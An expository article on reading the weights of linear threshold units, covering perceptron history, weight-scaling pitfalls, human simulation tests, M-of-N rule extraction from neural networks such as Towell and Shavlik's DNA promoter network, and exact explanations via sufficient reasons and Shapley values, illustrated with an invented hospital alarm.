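# Reading linear decision rules in neural units: what the weights say and who can understand them

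## What a linear threshold unit is and what it means to understand one

A linear threshold unit is the simplest kind of artificial neuron, the part that makes up neural networks. It multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold and 0 if it does not. Doctors do the same arithmetic when they add up points for a patient's symptoms, and lenders do something similar. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which is closely related to the threshold unit, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason. A linear threshold rule has only one weight per input plus a threshold, so a person ought to be able to read the rule off the numbers. How well that works depends largely on who is reading and what they hope to learn.

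### The unit and its origins

Write the inputs as x₁, …, xₙ and the weights as w₁, …, wₙ. The weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is the score, and the product of one weight and its input is that input's contribution to the score. The unit outputs 1 when the score is at least the threshold θ. Most textbooks move the threshold to the other side:

output = 1 if w·x + b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The constant b is the bias, and it equals −θ. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) give the example of a seesaw with seven equally spaced points where pebbles may lie. Each input is 1 if its point holds a pebble, the weight of point i is i − 4, and the seesaw tips to the right exactly when the weighted sum is greater than zero. Each weight here is the point's distance from the pivot, with a minus sign on the left, whereas few weights learned in training have such an obvious physical meaning.

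The linear threshold unit goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), who assumed in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* that a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same time, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, writes this neuron with whole-number weights. The original paper counts synapses instead, but three synapses from the same neuron are equivalent to a weight of 3. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, made the weights changeable. His units fire when the sum of excitatory and inhibitory impulses reaches the threshold, and reinforcement adds "value" to the active units, so that their later impulses count for more. A machine could then learn its own weights, which people had to interpret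 afterwards.

Training of this kind finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but for some very simple rules they do not. The standard example is exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose weights α and β and a threshold θ could produce it. With both inputs at 0, the score is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ > 0. Each input alone must make the unit fire, so α ≥ θ and β ≥ θ. But then α + β ≥ 2θ > θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, which breaks the rule. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, write out the same four conditions for the opposite rule, "both or neither", and add an argument that makes the failure easier to understand. The rule treats its two inputs alike, so if any pair of weights works, replacing both with their average also works. The score then depends only on how many inputs are 1. As that number goes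 from 0 to 1 to 2, the score would have to cross the threshold and come back, which it cannot do because it changes by the same amount at each step.

Two yes/no inputs give the four corners of a square, and the unit draws a line and outputs 1 for the corners on one side. Exclusive or has its 1s at two opposite corners, which no line can separate from the other two. By Levin's count, a line can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules on two inputs, all except exclusive or and its opposite. With three inputs the line becomes a plane that cuts a cube, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the same flat cut in higher dimensions. A single unit can compute exclusive or if it also receives the product x₁x₂ as an input, because the condition x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ ≥ 1 is true exactly when one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 and the other is 0. What a single unit can compute therefore depends heavily on which inputs someone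 chose to supply.

### Four signs at a bedside

In an invented example, a hospital alarm takes four yes/no inputs, with weight 3 for low blood pressure, 2 for age over 75, 2 for confusion and 1 for a fast pulse. The threshold is 4, so the bias is −4. The table gives the score for all 16 input combinations, first with these weights and then with weights of 35, 20, 21 and 9 and a threshold of 40.

| Other signs present | First weights, pressure normal | First weights, pressure low | Second weights, pressure normal | Second weights, pressure low |
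|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| fast pulse | 1 | 4 (alarm) | 9 | 44 (alarm) |
| age | 2 | 5 (alarm) | 20 | 55 (alarm) |
| confusion | 2 | 5 (alarm) | 21 | 56 (alarm) |
| age, fast pulse | 3 | 6 (alarm) | 29 | 64 (alarm) |
| confusion, fast pulse | 3 | 6 (alarm) | 30 | 65 (alarm) |
| age, confusion | 4 (alarm) | 7 (alarm) | 41 (alarm) | 76 (alarm) |
| age, confusion, fast pulse | 5 (alarm) | 8 (alarm) | 50 (alarm) | 85 (alarm) |

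The alarm sounds for 9 of the 16 combinations, and the whole rule fits into a sentence with no numbers in it: low blood pressure with any other sign, or age over 75 with confusion. (If all four weights were equal, the sentence would be a plain count, "at least M of these N signs", which goes by the name of an M-of-N rule.)

The second set of weights produces the same nine alarms, but someone who read the weights would draw different conclusions about how much each factor matters. Age and confusion have equal weights in the first set, while confusion has slightly more weight in the second. Low blood pressure has three times the weight of a fast pulse in the first set and nearly four times in the second. Weights of 95, 90, 60 and 6 with a threshold of 100 also give the same nine alarms, and there the ratio is almost sixteen to one. A nurse who watched the alarm for years without seeing the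 weights could not tell which set it used.

We can still infer some of the order of the weights from the decisions. The alarm stays silent for age with a fast pulse but goes off for low blood pressure with a fast pulse, so low blood pressure must outweigh age. It also stays silent for confusion with a fast pulse but goes off for confusion with age, so age must outweigh a fast pulse. The same reasoning works with age and confusion swapped, but we can't tell from any combination which of those two has the larger weight. Among the eight possible combinations of the other three signs, adding low blood pressure changes the decision in five, age in three, confusion in three and a fast pulse in one. These counts are a safer summary of what the alarm does than the weights, because they are the same for all three sets of weights.

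The slack can be much larger when there are many inputs and few cases. Levin draws on a 1965 theorem by Cover about points in general position, meaning points with no special alignment. If there are well under 2,000 such points in a 1,000-dimensional space, a single hyperplane can produce nearly any division of them into two classes. Levin describes such a space as saturated with potential classifiers. Weights that fit a modest set of cases are therefore one choice among a great many.

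### From yes or no to a probability

A unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1 is hard to train by small corrections, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. *NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) notes that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot train a step function. The common substitute is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped curve that turns w·x + b into a number between 0 and 1. Scaling up the weights and bias by the same factor makes the curve steeper and closer to a step.

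Logistic regression, the workhorse of medical statistics, computes exactly this function and treats the result p as the probability of some outcome. A little algebra turns the formula around:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The quantity on the left is the log-odds, so a weight w is the change in log-odds when its input increases by 1 and the other inputs stay fixed. The same increase multiplies the odds by exp(w), the odds ratio.

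Suppose the bedside alarm were a sigmoid unit with its original weights and a bias of −4. A fast pulse, with weight 1, multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and low blood pressure, with weight 3, multiplies them by about 20. How much a sign changes the probability depends on the patient's other signs. A fast pulse raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7% for a patient with no other sign, and from 27% to 50% for a patient with low blood pressure. Someone who has never learned about log-odds could easily take a weight of 1 to mean a fixed number of percentage points, and would be wrong about most patients.

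In the sigmoid version, different weights do produce different outputs. Multiplying every weight and the bias by ten leaves the step unit's behavior unchanged, but in the sigmoid unit it lowers the probability for the patient with low blood pressure alone from 27% to about 1 in 22,000. Someone who could see the exact probabilities for enough different patients could solve for the weights, which is impossible from the alarms alone.

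### Years, decades and the size of a weight

If the sigmoid unit uses age itself instead of the yes/no sign "over 75", with a weight of 0.05 per year, age looks trivial next to the fast pulse, which has a weight of 1. If we record age in decades, its weight becomes 0.5, and if we record it in centuries, its weight becomes 5, the largest in the unit. Every patient still gets the same probability, because an 80-year-old's age contributes 80 × 0.05, 8 × 0.5 or 0.8 × 5, all of which equal 4. The original weight on age is an amount of log-odds per year, while the weight on the pulse is an amount per fast pulse, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

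Even people who work on the subject overlook how weights depend on the units of their inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study of models that researchers regard as readable, states that in linear models the magnitude and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution". But changing an input's unit from years to decades changes the weight's magnitude, though not its sign, so magnitude doesn't indicate importance until the inputs share a scale.

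The usual fix is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input, so that it refers to a typical difference between patients instead of an arbitrary unit of measurement. This helps, but the rescaled weight depends on the population. For the same threshold unit, a weight of 0.05 per year of age becomes 1 in a general hospital where ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, and 0.25 in a nursing home where the standard deviation is 5 years.

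A related weakness of contributions is that they depend on where the scale starts. If we count age from 75 instead of from birth, age's contribution for an 80-year-old falls from 4 to 0.25, but the bias rises by 3.75, so the probability stays the same. Age could therefore drop from the top of a list of "main reasons" sorted by contribution without any change in the model's behaviour.

### Three questions under one word

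Researchers often call linear rules "interpretable" without explaining the term. Lipton objected in 2016 that the word covers several distinct ideas, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls it ill-defined. For a weighted rule, three questions matter most, and answering yes to one does not imply yes to the others.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. He denies that linear models are inherently simulatable, since one with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The bedside alarm is simulatable, and it is easier to work through with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 than with 35, 20, 21 and 9, even though the decisions are identical. This is why scoring systems, which are linear rules meant to be added up by hand, use few inputs and small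 whole-number weights.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global knowledge of a model's general patterns from local knowledge of the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan application. A person can add up a unit's score correctly and still explain a single decision poorly. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, confusion and a fast pulse, which contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the score. The total is 6, and the alarm sounds. Listing the three contributions can suggest that every sign was needed, but the alarm would still have sounded if either the confusion or the fast pulse alone had been absent. Low blood pressure is the only sign whose absence alone would have silenced it.

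A model can compute its outputs without error and still have weights that mislead a reader about the world, because a weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu risk, with vaccination among its inputs. The association with vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The likely explanation is that people at high risk get vaccinated more often, so vaccination stands in for frailty when the model has no other marker of it. A reader who took the positive weight at face value would conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

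Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality as a separate aim for this reason, and define it as the requirement that the change in output predicted after a change in input also occurs in the real system. Minsky and Papert had already urged similar caution. They remark that one expects a positive weight where a piece of evidence correlates with the conclusion, but ask readers to take the idea of correlation "only as a suggestive analogy". In the bedside alarm, the weight of 2 on confusion shows how the alarm treats confusion. We need evidence from outside the unit to determine whether confusion puts a patient in danger or only tends to accompany something that does.

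### Testing whether someone has understood

People can be confident that they understand a rule and still be wrong, so it helps to have a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field relied on the standard "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then improve models within that class without asking whether anyone could follow them. The remedies Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed included two tasks that later experimenters adopted.

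In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, the person might have to predict whether the alarm sounds for a 60-year-old patient who is confused and has a fast pulse but normal blood pressure. Her score is 3, so it does not. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must find a change to the input that would produce a different output. For the same patient, either low blood pressure or an age over 75 would make the alarm sound.

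*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) shows both tasks in a questionnaire about a neural network that detects a particular behaviour in students. In the forward task, participants see five consecutive student actions and say whether the network would flag them. In the counterfactual task, they see the actions and whether the network flagged them, then choose from a list the change that would alter the result, such as adding or removing a particular action.

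"Counterfactual simulation" has since acquired a second meaning. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave people an input that had already been altered and asked them to predict the model's response. They believed that nobody had yet measured counterfactual simulation for machine learning models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term in the same way. For a linear rule whose weights are visible, this task is much easier than the 2017 task of finding a change that would alter the output, because it only requires forward simulation with new numbers. Finding the change requires knowing how far the score is from the threshold and which inputs could make up the difference. Without a qualifier, "counterfactual simulation" is best reserved for the task of finding the change.

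High scores on either task can be misinterpreted. An experienced doctor may predict the output of an accurate alarm by judging the patient well, without understanding the weights, so a fair test needs cases where the model is wrong. Even a perfect score is no evidence that the weights describe the world accurately, because a person can perfectly simulate a bad model.

Who takes the test, and under what conditions, also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate experiments in which domain experts do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, from cheaper ones in which laypeople do a simplified version of a task. They add that a bedside decision leaves little time for understanding, while a scientist may have hours. For a weighted rule, expertise in the subject also differs from expertise in the arithmetic. A doctor knows far better than a layperson what low blood pressure means for a patient,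 but without training in statistics may be no better at interpreting a log-odds of 3.

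## The DNA promoter network: turning weighted units into counting rules

One way to help a reader who cannot interpret weights is to replace them with a counting rule. A linear threshold unit with equal weights only counts its active inputs, so an M-of-N rule ("at least M of these N inputs are active") describes it completely. Training rarely produces equal weights, but it often produces groups of similar ones. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used these groups to turn trained networks into M-of-N rules. Their best-known example is a small network that recognises promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds so that a gene can become active.

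### From biologists' rules to a network

DNA is a string of four nucleotides, written A, G, T and C. Towell and Shavlik took rules from the biological literature about which nucleotides promoters usually have at particular positions. According to these rules, a promoter needs the right nucleotides in two regions, roughly 10 and 35 positions before where transcription of the gene begins. It also needs nucleotides elsewhere that give the DNA helix a suitable twist. Each of these three requirements had four alternative patterns.

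The data consisted of 53 known promoters and 53 other sequences, cut at random from viral DNA that does not bind the polymerase. Each sequence had 57 nucleotides, and each position had four yes/no inputs, one for each possible nucleotide, for a total of 228 inputs.

On their own, the rules classified none of the 106 sequences as promoters, so they were right half the time. They failed because a pattern had to match in full, and no nucleotide in a pattern appears in every promoter. One pattern for the region near −10 requires three nucleotides, each of which occurs in about 85% of promoters. If they occurred independently, all three would be present in only 61% of promoters, but at least two would be present in 94%. Requiring only two also lets more sequences match by accident. In random DNA with equally common nucleotides, the share of matching sequences rises from under 2% to about 16%.

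Towell and Shavlik's program KBANN (for knowledge-based artificial neural network) converts such rules into units. A rule that requires all three of its conditions becomes a linear threshold unit with three equal weights w and a threshold between 2w and 3w. If the threshold drops to between w and 2w, the same unit requires at least two of the three. KBANN puts large weights on the conditions in a rule and small weights on other inputs, so before training the network gives the same answers as the rules. Training can then relax a rule gradually. Towell and Shavlik suspected this was one reason their approach beat programs that edit the rules directly, since those have to add or delete whole conditions.

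### Why listing every subset fails

The trained network had about 3,000 links that had to be turned back into rules. The established approach, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, searches each unit for sets of inputs whose weights guarantee that it fires, whatever the other inputs are. Each set becomes an if-then rule. For the bedside alarm, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 4, this gives four short rules: low blood pressure paired with each of the other three signs, and age paired with confusion.

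A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 16 for the alarm and 1,024 for ten inputs, but about 4 × 10⁶⁸ for a unit that receives all 228 DNA inputs. A clever search can skip most of them, but the list of answers can still be enormous. If a unit fires when any 10 of its 20 inputs are active, 184,756 minimal subsets make it fire. A list of if-then rules must include every one of them to reproduce the unit exactly, while a single counting rule covers them all.

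Practical versions of SUBSET therefore did not search for every possible rule. Towell and Shavlik cite 1988 work in which Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

Counting rules alone don't remove the explosion, because there are a great many of them too. *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* puts the number of possible M-of-N rules at 393,660 for a unit with ten inputs and at over 46 billion for one with twenty. But there is no need to try them all, because the weights show which inputs are roughly interchangeable.

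### Six steps from weights to a count

Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1, so that each link carries either its full weight or nothing. It also assumes that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, so that the unit for the −10 region still detects that region and its rule can keep the region's name.

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps with a seven-input unit that has a threshold of 10.9. Three of its weights lie between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four between 1.0 and 1.2. The method first groups similar weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. It then replaces each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 or 1.1.

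The third step drops groups that cannot change the decision. The four small weights add up to 4.4. With one large weight they total 10.5, still below the threshold, while two large weights alone total 12.2, which is above it, so MofN drops the small group. Most real units are not this tidy, so MofN also applies a looser test. It sets each group's contribution to zero on every training example and drops the group if the unit's output never flips. This test can drop a group that matters if the training data doesn't include a case where it changes the output.

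Averaging and dropping weights can change when a unit fires, so the fourth step freezes the remaining weights and retrains only the biases. The fifth step writes the unit as a rule that fires if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9. The sixth step simplifies this rule to "2 of {A, C, F}".

Units with several groups are messier. Suppose a unit fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. MofN rewrites this as three rules:

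- 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- all of X, Y and Z

If removing the weights would take more than five rules, MofN leaves them in.

### What the promoter rules looked like

Towell and Shavlik repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest. They show the error rates as bars without printing the numbers, but they report that the extracted rules and the network did not differ significantly in test error on promoters. The rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET and from three programs that learn rules without a network.

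A second DNA task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the pieces that cells cut out before they make a protein. The extracted rules made slightly fewer test errors than the network, but the difference was not significant. Towell and Shavlik explain that the network had overfitted, meaning that its many small weights reflected accidents of the training data, and that extraction removed those weights. This seems plausible, because in earlier tests the rules had also beaten the promoter network, and the advantage vanished once they trained the network in a way that reduced overfitting. But to the extent that the rules are more accurate than the network, they describe it less faithfully.

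The M-of-N rules also had higher fidelity than SUBSET's. On the training examples, they agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. But when the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with it in only 10% of cases for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so a reader would have learned little from them about where the network goes wrong. (The promoter figures contain a small error, since Towell and Shavlik report 98% agreement when the network was right, and 98% and 10% cannot average out to 99%.)

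SUBSET produced 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions in total, while the M-of-N method produced only nine rules from a network trained on all the examples. None of the nine uses the twist of the helix, because the network had learned to ignore it. A program that edits rules directly had also dropped it. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had supposed, but the evidence is fairly weak because the data included only 53 promoters.

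The nine rules are still hard to read. Five of the eight that describe the two regions contain weights, some of them negative. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" and were not fully satisfied with them. They say the rules can be written in a form close to the weight matrices that biologists already use, so an expert might not mind the remaining numbers, but they did not test this. They base their claim that the rules are comprehensible on counts of rules and conditions and on their own reading of the results.

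The method also needs a network that started out as rules, and DNA may suit it unusually well. The polymerase can bond with a promoter at several sites and needs only enough of those bonds to form, so the biological process may also follow a counting rule.

### Two of four signs

MofN counts only within groups of similar weights. The bedside alarm has weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and only the two equal weights are close enough to merge. MofN would therefore return three rules that together match the alarm exactly: low blood pressure with at least 1 of {age, confusion}, low blood pressure with a fast pulse, and age with confusion. To get a single count, we have to force all four weights into one group. Their average is 2, so with a threshold of 4 the alarm becomes "2 of 4", a checklist with one point per sign.

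"2 of 4" agrees with the alarm on 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions are age with a fast pulse and confusion with a fast pulse. Both score 3 in the original unit, which does not trigger the alarm, but the checklist does. Any other threshold makes more errors. For example, "1 of 4" is wrong on six combinations and "3 of 4" on four. The table compares "2 of 4" with other simplifications. Its last column counts the conditions in each rule when written out as a list of sufficient combinations, so "2 of 4" becomes six pairs, or 12 conditions.

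| Rule | Agreement | Where it differs from the alarm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| low blood pressure | 13 of 16 | false alarm for low pressure alone; silent for age with confusion, with or without a fast pulse | 1 |
| 2 of {low pressure, age, confusion} | 15 of 16 | silent for low pressure with a fast pulse | 6 |
| low pressure with any other sign, or age with confusion | 16 of 16 | nowhere | 8 |
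| 2 of 4 | 14 of 16 | false alarms for age with a fast pulse and confusion with a fast pulse | 12 |

The agreement figures count each of the 16 combinations once, regardless of how common it is. On a ward full of elderly patients with fast pulses, "2 of 4" could disagree with the alarm far more often than two times in sixteen. The rule also doesn't show that low blood pressure counts for more than the other signs, which a nurse might well want to know.

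The second rule is shorter and makes only one error, but that error is a missed alarm for a patient who may be going into shock. A fidelity score gives this the same weight as a false alarm for an elderly patient with a fast pulse, while a hospital would surely consider the missed alarm worse. MofN would produce a pair of rules equivalent to the second rule if no patient in the training data had low blood pressure and a fast pulse without any other sign, because the looser test would then drop the fast pulse.

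### Deeper networks

Results from before 2025 mostly concern networks far smaller than those in use today. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that the first method appeared in 1988 and that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and had recently revived. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

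Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, brought M-of-N rules back to see how far they would go in deeper networks. A convolutional network processes an image by applying the same small set of weights to one patch after another. For a single neuron, they sort the inputs by the size of their weights and try every M-of-N rule on the top N inputs, which reduces an exponential search to roughly n² candidates. They then pick the rule with the lowest value of

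E + βC,

where E is the share of cases in which rule and neuron disagree, C is a measure of the rule's length, and β sets the penalty for length. C comes from the number of conditions in the written-out rule, M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N, which they put on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1.

For a neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule they show is a 5-of-13 rule, which has 6,435 conditions when written out. A mild penalty on length led to a 3-of-4 rule, with 12 conditions and nearly twice the error. A heavy penalty left a single input, with about five times the original error. Measured by number of conditions, the "2 of 4" rule in the bedside table is longer than the exact rule, although most people would probably find "2 of 4" easier to remember.

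In two of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's three networks for handwritten digits, only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate. Rules also worked well for the final layers of networks for other images, agreeing with them at least 98.7% of the time with a small penalty on length. The layer just before the last was the hardest to describe with rules. They think this is because many of its inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but have a real effect together. For example, if the seven-input unit's threshold had been 10.4 instead of 10.9, its four small weights could have changed the decision. In the third digit network, which learned its earlier layers by compressing and reconstructing images, even the final layer had no accurate rule of any length.

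Good rules may still exist despite these failures, since the search considers only the inputs with the largest weights. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call the evidence tentative. They also tested a promoter network with 25 hidden neurons and reached 89% agreement. This figure is not directly comparable with the 99% from 1993, because they described individual hidden neurons and used 10,000 synthetic sequences.

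Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, took the opposite approach and let the rules be as long as necessary to match the network exactly. Their method handles networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs must be categories, such as a tomato's colour and size. Within any one combination of categories each unit behaves linearly, so the method can work forward through the layers and list the combinations that lead to each decision. It reduces their toy network for ripe tomatoes to the rule "red, and medium or big". Combining the lists is difficult in larger networks because a unit with p inputs, each with n rules, can have nᵖ combinations to consider.

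### A neuron built for reading

*NEWRON* (2021) changes the unit itself instead of extracting rules from ordinary units. Siciliano and colleagues reverse the usual order of adding and thresholding, so the unit first applies a separate threshold to each input and then adds the resulting 0s and 1s. The sum is a count, and when a neuron in the next layer applies a threshold to it, the result is an M-of-N rule that a reader can take directly from the parameters.

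Their example is MONK-2, an artificial puzzle with six attributes in which the answer is yes when exactly two of them equal 1. A single linear threshold unit cannot solve it, even when given six yes/no inputs for whether each attribute equals 1, for the same reason that it cannot compute exclusive or. The first neuron in the new design counts how many attributes are below 1.1. Because the attributes are whole numbers from 1 upwards, this is the number that equal 1. One neuron in the second layer tests whether the count is above 1.9, and another tests whether it is below 2.1. The output is 1 only if both tests succeed, so the network computes "exactly two". Without counting, the same rule takes 15 if-then rules with six conditions each. Towell and Shavlik used this puzzle in 1993, and their network failed to learn it from seven of fifteen slightly wrong sets of starting rules.

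On MONK-2, a puzzle designed around counting, the design of Siciliano and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with strict yes/no thresholds, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary neural network and 54.5% for logistic regression. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, the strict version reached 80.2% and the ordinary network 83.1%. Smoother versions often did better, but their gradual thresholds make them harder to read.

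Siciliano and colleagues concede that even the strict version can produce rules that are too long. The last layer also reintroduces weights, with a trainable multiplier for each input. To describe that layer in full, a reader has to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of its n inputs, the same problem SUBSET had.

### Checking that a rule holds

A counting rule is easy to check for a single linear threshold unit with positive weights and yes/no inputs. The rule "if at least M of these N signs are present, the unit fires" holds exactly when the M smallest of the N signs' weights add up to at least the threshold. For "2 of 4" in the bedside alarm, the two smallest weights are 1 and 2, which add up to only 3, so the rule fails. For "2 of {low pressure, age, confusion}", they are 2 and 2, which add up to 4 and reach the threshold. That rule therefore never causes a false alarm, although it misses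 one combination.

Extracted rules are harder to check in networks with several layers. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether an extracted rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. If the rule is false, anyone given a counterexample can quickly verify that it is. But no known method can always confirm quickly that a rule has no counterexample, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

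Wurm's proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses containing three conditions each, and solving it means finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if such an assignment exists. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve these puzzles, which are known to be hard. The rule is very simple, so the difficulty comes from the network. M-of-N rules are at least as hard to check, because they include such rules as a special case.

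This result concerns the worst case, and many particular networks may be easy to check. Still, Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although methods for extracting them had existed for about thirty years. The fidelity figures from 1993 and 2020 measure agreement only on samples, so the rules may or may not match the networks on other inputs.

Wurm also proved that no finite set of such rules can uniquely determine a ReLU network unless the network's output is constant. A non-constant output must slope somewhere. One can shift the inputs slightly within a small box there without producing any output value that the network did not already produce in that box, and this gives a different network that obeys all the same rules. The theorem concerns exact outputs for inputs that vary continuously. A list of rules can be complete when there are finitely many possible inputs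 and the output is yes or no, as in the tomato example.

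## One decision explained exactly, by one unit and by several voting together

A counting rule describes what a unit does for every patient, but a doctor usually wants to know why the alarm went off for one of them. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, is over 75 and confused, and has a normal pulse. With the weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, her score is 7, which is above the threshold of 4.

### Which signs were enough

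A sufficient reason is a set of the patient's input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets software reject papers. An author might be told that the paper was rejected because it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it could have changed the decision.

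To test whether a set of signs is sufficient, we assume every other sign is absent, which is the worst case because all the alarm's weights are positive. Low blood pressure alone then guarantees a score of 3, which is too low. Low blood pressure with either age or confusion guarantees 5, and age with confusion guarantees 4. These three pairs are the patient's smallest sufficient reasons, and none of them includes her normal pulse.

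*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method that avoids trying every set of inputs. For each input, the method computes how far the score would fall if that input took its least favourable value. For this patient, the falls are 3, 2, 2 and 0. The last is 0 because a normal pulse is already the least favourable value. If all four inputs took their least favourable values, the score would be 0, which is 4 short of the threshold. A sufficient reason therefore has to keep inputs whose falls add up to at least 4. The method adds inputs in order, starting with the largest fall. Since 3 is too little and 3 + 2 is enough, it stops with low blood pressure and either age or confusion.

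This always finds a smallest reason, because the k inputs with the largest falls protect the score at least as much as any other k inputs, so if they are not enough, no other k will be. It is also fast, since sorting n numbers takes roughly n log n steps, while trying every set would mean checking 2ⁿ of them. The task resembles the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable objects into a limited space. That problem is hard in general, but Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that this case is easy because every input adds exactly one item to the explanation, however large its weight.

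Their own example is a classifier that guesses whether a listener is young or older from which of four radio stations they like. It multiplies probabilities, so taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the same method applies. For one listener, the four falls are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and the ones we keep must total more than 12.26. The first two total 12.33, so the listener's liking for the first station and dislike of the second are enough to determine the guess. They pass the threshold by only 0.07, and a sufficient reason doesn't show that margin.

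A doctor who sees only one reason, such as low blood pressure together with age, might also wrongly conclude that confusion played no part. Marques-Silva and colleagues extend their method to list every minimal reason, meaning every set of findings that is enough to guarantee the decision but would not be if any one finding were removed. The method continues to find each new reason quickly, but the list can grow as long as SUBSET's lists of if-then rules.

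### What contributions leave out

Low blood pressure contributes 3 to this patient's total, two other signs contribute 2 each, and the normal pulse contributes 0. For patients with a normal pulse, the alarm sounds exactly when at least two of the other three signs are present, so those three are interchangeable despite their unequal contributions. This patient's alarm would still sound if any one of them were removed, but not if any two were. The extra weight on low blood pressure affects the decision only for patients with a fast pulse.

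Contributions are even less helpful when some weights are negative. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a unit with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5. For the input 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 the score is 6, so the unit fires. The third input contributes −3 × 0 = 0, which would put it near the bottom of any list ranked by contribution. Yet if it switched to 1, the score would drop to 3, below the threshold. The smallest sufficient reason consists of the first, third and fourth inputs, and every sufficient reason includes the third.

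Shapley values, a popular alternative, come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, imagine revealing a patient's inputs one at a time and recording how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a linear score the order makes no difference, because revealing an input always replaces its average contribution with its actual one. The Shapley value is therefore

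w × (x − μ),

where μ is the input's average value, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also states. The table shows the results for the patient against a background population in which each sign is present half the time, independently of the others. It also gives Shapley values for the alarm's decision, which counts as 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't.

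| Patient's sign | Contribution | Shapley value, score | Shapley value, decision | Smallest sufficient reasons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low blood pressure | 3 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 2 of 3 |
| over 75 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 2 of 3 |
| confusion | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 2 of 3 |
| normal pulse | 0 | −0.5 | −0.03 | none |

The Shapley values for the score add up to 3, the difference between the patient's score of 7 and the background average of 4. They explain why she scores higher than the average patient, so they depend on which patients are averaged. If the background were a ward where everyone is over 75, her age would have a Shapley value of 0, but it would still belong to two of her three smallest sufficient reasons.

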